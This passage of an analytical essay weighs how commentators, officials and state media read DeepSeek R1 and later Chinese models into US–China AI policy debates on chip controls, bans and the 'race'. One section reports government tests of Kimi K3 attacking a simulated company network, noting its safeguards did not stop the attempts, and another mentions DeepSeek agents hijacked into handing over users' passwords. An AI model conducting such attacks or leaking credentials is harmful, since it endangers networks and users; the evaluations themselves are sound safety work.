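Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded from these tests that DeepSeek trailed far behind, and that its weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The 2024 warnings, however, were about a China strong enough to overtake the United States. Poor security in R1-0528 supports Lutnick's advice to buy American, but it does not support the earlier fear of Chinese superiority.

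### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

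The other test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and K3 managed none. The gap was similar three months earlier, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of hacking problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

K3 was clearly behind, but an attacker may not need the best model. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

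1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier than a real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. At a well-run company, the first failed attempt might alert someone. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

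K3 may be closer to the American models in practical usefulness to criminals than it is in test scores. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot also cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

K3's release divided the American AI industry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models give American defenders more tools. Huang is right that defenders can use K3 to look for their own weaknesses, but an attacker needs only one serious weakness that they missed.

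The K3 tests are the best evidence so far that a Chinese model could help someone harm Americans, but they don't match the 2024 warnings well. The danger comes from a private company giving its model away, which is close to the opposite of what Altman feared, and criminals can use K3 against Chinese companies too. The tests also came 18 months after R1, a much weaker model, so they can't justify what people concluded in January 2025.

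### The order to remove DeepSeek

American states began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state-issued devices.

The federal government took much longer to act across its civilian agencies. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order requiring them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order dates from 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology but exempts national security systems.

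*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's reasons for the ban. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, collects personal information and tracks users online, and an official's prompts might pass sensitive material to the Chinese government. Mullin thought this "could produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. Johnson points out that some of these concerns apply equally to American models. DeepSeek differs in that its servers are in China and the Chinese government has the power to demand the data.

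These are sensible reasons for keeping DeepSeek's app off government computers. They do not explain why the order also covers an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, since that product does not need to send prompts abroad. CAISI's hijacking tests would better justify that part of the order, at least for models as insecure as R1-0528.

The Global Times published its editorial the next day. It is not an official government statement, but it gives the usual Chinese case that Washington had treated Huawei and TikTok the same way and had no hard evidence against DeepSeek. The newspaper complained that every charge relied on words such as "may" and "might". It has a point, since Mullin's published reasons describe what could happen. A government doesn't have to wait for a breach before changing its software, but such a precaution is not evidence that DeepSeek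 has harmed anyone.

The argument that DeepSeek's openness exposes its security to worldwide scrutiny is weaker. Openness does allow that scrutiny, and when CAISI examined DeepSeek, it found agents that handed over their users' passwords.

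## Whether R1 was fitted to views people already held

Most people who drew a lesson from R1 in January 2025 found that it supported something they already wanted. Supporters of chip controls asked for tighter ones, critics called the controls futile, and the White House's AI adviser took R1 as proof that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Some of these people may have been right all along, but others may have been fitting R1 to a view they would have held whatever had happened.

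Three questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the speaker say beforehand what would count against the view?
2. Would the speaker have read the opposite event, a weak Chinese model, the same way?
3. Did the speaker change any recommendation afterwards?

None of these questions is decisive. Nobody can know what people would have said if DeepSeek had never released R1, though their remarks about other Chinese failures and successes give some idea. Someone who foresaw R1 also had no reason to change their advice. And a view may still be true even if people fitted R1 to it, because the questions test only whether R1 is evidence for that view.

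| Speakers | Said beforehand what would count against the view? | Would have read a weak model the same way? | Changed their advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Probably | A little; most of its proposals were older than R1 |
| Amodei | Only after R1 | Probably, on chips | Yes, on the H20 and later on distillation |
| Critics of chip controls | Seldom | Probably, in most cases | No |
| American politicians | No | Probably | Not in any consistent direction |
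| Chinese state media | No | Almost certainly | No |
| Critics of the "race" framing | In part | In part | No |

### The Sputnik comparison

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, posted on 26 January 2025 that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the US government responded by creating NASA and spending more on science education. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment implies that a rival had done something Americans could not, that it took them by surprise, and that the government should respond on a similar scale.

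Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) that DeepSeek had surprised Washington even though its research was public. But he called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" for three reasons. Sputnik was a leap ahead, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. The Soviet Union kept its technology closed, while DeepSeek gave its models away. Soviet engineers built Sputnik with Soviet technology, but DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and a model design that Google researchers had invented.

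Fist's estimate of an eight-month gap applies to V3. R1 was closer than that to o1 in mathematics but, unlike Sputnik, it still came second. Sputnik also had an obvious military meaning because, as China Daily recalls, the Soviet Union tested intercontinental missiles in the same year. R1's mathematics scores gave Americans no comparable reason to fear an attack.

The columnist Zakaria argues in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that R1 was in some ways "a much bigger deal" than Sputnik. He says few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy was generally more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company competing with the best American ones. He is right that China is a broader competitor than the Soviet Union was, but people knew that before R1. It is also a difference between the two cases, so it does little to support the comparison.

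Some writers' recommendations did not depend on whether the Sputnik comparison was accurate. Entrepreneur Sebastien Laye's opinion piece in The Hill, *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, argues that the United States was not behind the way it had been in 1957. Laye then asks for an "Apollo Program for AI" and stricter chip controls, and ends by urging Americans to embrace "this new Sputnik moment".

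Fist also wanted large federal research programmes, many of which his institute had proposed before the hearing. But his request for a government team able to assess foreign models before they made headlines does follow from what happened in January. Such a team would have been useful whether DeepSeek's next model turned out strong or weak, and it would address the one part of the Sputnik comparison that fits.

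### Wake-up calls in Washington

On 27 January, the Senate's Democratic leader, Schumer, told colleagues that DeepSeek's announcement was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The next day he called it a wake-up call that Congress "desperately needs" and something "few could have imagined" (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, 2025). These statements are hard to reconcile, because he had set the priority a year or two before the event that he said few could have imagined. He probably meant that R1 was the kind of thing he had feared. Still, he asked for more legislation and investment, as he had before, and it is hard to believe that a poor Chinese model would have led him to ask for less.

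Republicans drew other lessons from R1. In *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, Steidler reports that Trump called it a "positive" and "a wakeup call for our industries". Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that Senator Mike Rounds thought the country was "on the right track". Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote in a post quoted by NBC DFW that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" Biden's order. Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have influenced his decision. R1 would support Sacks's claim only if the order had been slowing American laboratories, and a Chinese model's test scores are not evidence of that.

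R1 was also used to argue against state AI laws. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, gave a careful account of the model and then warned that America was "sleepwalking into a state patchwork" of AI rules. He may be right about the rules, but most of those he described were still bills and could not have helped DeepSeek catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. It quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China.

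Many politicians had accepted the idea of an AI race with China long before DeepSeek was famous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials and found them determined above all "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

In January 2025, Trump and Schumer both called R1 a wake-up call, a description that did not imply any particular policy. It was politically useful to both men, since Schumer was trying to pass AI legislation and Trump was trying to remove restrictions on American companies. In December 2025, Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Schumer attacked the decision in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, saying that it would help China in the AI race.

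### OpenAI in July 2024 and March 2025

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. He wrote that R1 mattered less for its abilities, which were "at best on par with several US models", than as "a gauge of the state of this competition". He said it showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". R1 supports that claim, which was more specific than Altman's 2024 statement that American leadership was "far from guaranteed".

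OpenAI did worse on openness. Altman (2024) had predicted that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's benefits. Eight months later, Lehane complained that DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and that users would give up their privacy and security. OpenAI saw a danger both in China keeping AI to itself and in a Chinese company giving it away, so it cannot count either outcome as confirmation.

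Lehane wrote that his proposals came from or updated OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, first published a week before R1's release. He wanted Washington to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work and to shield them from state laws, noting that legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Both changes would help OpenAI just as much if DeepSeek did not exist, but he tied them to China, writing that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies and that Chinese developers probably ignore copyright.

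Lehane also suggested that friendly countries ban Chinese AI equipment, along with Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Altman had not asked for this in 2024. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) objected that OpenAI was asking the government to ban a competitor, and called the argument a "tiresome trope" after Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI plainly stood to gain from a ban, but it could still be right about DeepSeek. The better objection is that Lehane stated as fact that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek, though there was little evidence of this in January 2025.

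In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, having at first declined. Axios wrote that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". The letter does not flatly contradict the submission, since a government can ban insecure products without banning open weights in general, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed a great deal. The change seems to have come from K3 and pressure from the rest of the industry rather than from R1.

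### Controls that work or controls that are needed

A more serious charge against Amodei and other supporters of chip controls is that no Chinese model could count against their position. They could take a weak model as evidence that the controls are working and a strong one as evidence that the controls are needed more than ever.

Supporters of export controls have cited both Chinese weakness and Chinese success in defence of the controls. On 6 January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the controls "appear to have been effective", because the head of a leading Chinese AI company had complained about them. Three weeks later Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". RAND argued that R1 "underscores the need for smarter export controls", and the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument in *DeepSeek's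 success reinforces the case for export controls*. In September 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where Pottinger chairs the China programme, credited the controls with leaving China's companies dependent on inferior chips.

Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* makes both arguments. It concedes that Chinese laboratories built globally competitive models with a fraction of the Americans' computing power, and concludes that there has "never been a more important time" to restrict their access to computing power.

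Probability theory explains what is wrong with gaining confidence either way. Before an event, a person's confidence in a view must equal the average of what it would be after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

confidence now = P(strong model) × confidence after a strong model + P(weak model) × confidence after a weak model

Suppose someone is 60% confident that the controls are worth having and thinks there is a 40% chance of a strong Chinese model (these numbers are invented). If a strong model would raise her confidence to 70%, a weak one must lower it to about 53%, since 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.53 ≈ 0.60. If either result would raise her confidence to 70%, it should have been 70% from the start.

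The charge, however, conflates whether the controls work, which depends on how much they slow China down, with whether they are needed, which depends on how much harm would follow if China caught up. A strong Chinese model may suggest that the controls are working poorly and also make them more important, so a government could sensibly keep them whether China's models prove strong or weak. China can also have both poor chips and good models, so the Foundation for Defense of Democracies was not contradicting Amodei. But if the controls are worth keeping either way, R1 is only a weak argument for them.

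To support his stronger claim that R1 made the controls more important, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. If China has the talent, chips are the main thing holding it back, so denying them matters more. That argument works for someone who had underrated DeepSeek, but Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. The more he had already expected from DeepSeek, the less R1 should have changed how important he thought the controls were.

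### Who had expected a strong Chinese model

Supporters can reply that it is consistent to keep a policy after an event they expected. This is a good reply if they said so before the event, since anyone can claim afterwards to have expected it.

Amodei's public record offers little evidence that he expected a model like R1. His op-ed with Pottinger appeared 11 days after DeepSeek announced V3, which he later said Anthropic had certainly noticed. Yet the op-ed doesn't mention V3, and apart from its warning about data centres abroad, it gives readers little reason to expect a strong Chinese model. Perhaps he and Pottinger had finished writing before V3 came out. He may well have privately expected something like R1, but readers in early January couldn't have known that.

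Ball wrote on 28 January that the controls "were always unlikely to stop" a single Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark. He may have thought so all along, but his article cites no earlier forecast, and he concedes that some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by then.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, has a much better claim. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which he co-wrote, appeared 14 months before R1. It describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that smaller developers can afford to reproduce abilities that only the biggest spenders had before. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to build something better still. By this argument, followers would keep reaching the leaders' earlier abilities while the leaders advanced.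 This fairly describes V3 but only partly describes R1, which arrived sooner after o1 than the argument suggests.

The paper also says that if the leaders reach a performance ceiling, where more computing power adds little, efficiency gains will let everyone else catch up. Contest mathematics may be an example, since scores cannot go above 100% and Chinese models have stayed closest to American ones in that subject.

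In January 2025 Heim and Huang applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*. They thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective, because the rules had real force only from October 2023 and Chinese companies were still using data centres built before them. The "real test" would come when those data centres needed expanding. If training the next generation of models took 100,000 chips, the controls should hold Chinese developers back significantly.

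This forecast was made before the result was known and could be proved wrong. Kimi K3's strength in July 2026 is some evidence against it and Moonshot's shortage of chips is some evidence for it, but nobody can judge it properly without knowing how many chips K3's training took. Their argument that January 2025 was too early to call the controls a failure also applies to supporters such as Amodei and Pottinger, who called them effective.

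### Amodei's position in July 2026

K3's release led some American officials to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions, but Anthropic did not. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were a public good if they lacked dangerous abilities.

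His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States had and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether it published the weights was irrelevant to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights increase this second risk because nobody can withdraw them, but banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or terrorists. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

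He was already indifferent to open weights in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that he would have written almost the same essay about a closed Chinese model and that the availability of weights was "mostly a red herring". His position on distillation did change. In January 2025 he took no position on whether DeepSeek had copied American models, but by July 2026 he wanted government action. Anthropic had by then accused three Chinese companies of collecting millions of Claude's answers, which gave him a reason to change his mind that had nothing to do with R1.

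The new emphasis also makes his view of chips harder to disprove. In January 2025 he expected that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly, and it did not. He now argues that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow, bringing it "to within a few months" of the American frontier. This may be true, but it means that a Chinese model three months behind no longer counts against his view that chips hold China back.

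He made one claim that could be refuted, that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He would be wrong if a Chinese company beat every American model using Chinese chips. But because he also describes smuggling as "rampant", outsiders would need to know where the company's chips came from before they could show he was wrong.

Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which he acknowledged would protect American companies more directly. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* raised a different objection in January 2025, that he had offered a choice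 only between American and Chinese dominance. It also pointed out that he worried about China's military use of AI when American AI companies were already working with their own military.

### Critics of the controls

Critics of the controls can argue that weak Chinese models pose no threat that would justify the lost sales, or that strong ones show the controls have failed. Brookings suggested that the controls might be speeding China up, and also complained that they cost American companies business while doing little for American leadership. The second complaint would still have applied if R1 had been weak.

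Nine days after R1's release, Zhang (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek represents a challenge to US tech oligopolies* that the chip restrictions had "had the opposite effect". R1 alone cannot show this, and it supports an explanation written afterwards less than it would have supported a forecast. If a critic had written in early 2024 that scarce chips would soon push a Chinese company into building an unusually efficient model, R1 would have been strong support.

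The economist Eichengreen (2025), in *Questionable effectiveness of US export controls*, was more careful. He described American attempts in the 1960s to keep advanced computers from France, which got around them with slightly older machines and tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. He accepted that the chip controls might work better, but called DeepSeek "at least one data point" suggesting otherwise. R1 doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The French case weakens Amodei's argument less than it seems to, because Amodei wants only a delay that covers the few years he thinks will matter.

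The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) proposed that controls can succeed and still miss their strategic goal. This is possible, but it fits almost any Chinese model unless someone first defines the goal. Among critics of the controls, chip sellers had the most money at stake. Nvidia argued that withholding its chips from China would only win customers for Huawei, which is reasonable but also serves Nvidia's financial interest.

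### Chinese state media

Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrated R1 in February 2025 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. In March it said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. Liu and Widder (2026), who studied this coverage in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that Xinhua also accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry. If R1 had been poor, that accusation would have explained why. Beijing wants the controls lifted, and one of these arguments supports lifting them whether Chinese companies' models are good or bad.

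People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the Sputnik comparison as Cold War thinking and traced the "DeepSeek Moment" to thousands of years of Chinese civilisation, which it said favours sharing technology over outcompeting rivals. That claim is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's boast about the lead. The Xi Jinping speeches and letters it gives dates for are from 2022 and 2023, well before R1, so the article fits the model to themes he was already using. In the same month, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

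In February 2025, China Daily quoted an answer from DeepSeek's model that technology's "inclusive nature" mattered more than competition. The newspaper acknowledged that this was not the company's official view but wrote that it carried "symbolic weight". Given what American testers later found about DeepSeek's models and Communist Party narratives, the answer is not an independent opinion.

### The race as an American invention

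Some critics deny that the US and China are in a race at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. The columnist Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, thought the comparison with Sputnik revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek.

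Good evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first would count against the view, as the point about two competitors implies. R1 was not such evidence, but one company's behaviour also doesn't show that the state has no such plans. Xinhua's claim that China had taken the lead slightly weakens the idea that only Americans talk this way, although leading in AI is a more modest aim than racing to superintelligence.

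Liu and Widder compared what American officials, Xinhua, and users of Reddit and the Chinese forum Zhihu wrote about R1. American officials treated DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as a leak in the export controls, and Xinhua treated them as proof that a blockade had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, while engineers on Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. This is good evidence that people fitted R1 to their existing concerns. Liu and Widder also conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", but that doesn't follow, because governments can really be competing even if commentators misread every event.

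The critics also argue that talk of a race leads to spending on data centres and to restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China may start racing if the story becomes widely believed. Both could well happen. But then a Chinese crash programme would not refute the critics either, because they could say Washington provoked it. To make their claim testable, they would have to say now how a programme that Beijing had always intended would differ from one that Washington provoked, for example in when it began. Their own interests are more political than commercial. People who want AI regulated have reason to hope the race is unreal, because it is the argument against regulation they hear most often.
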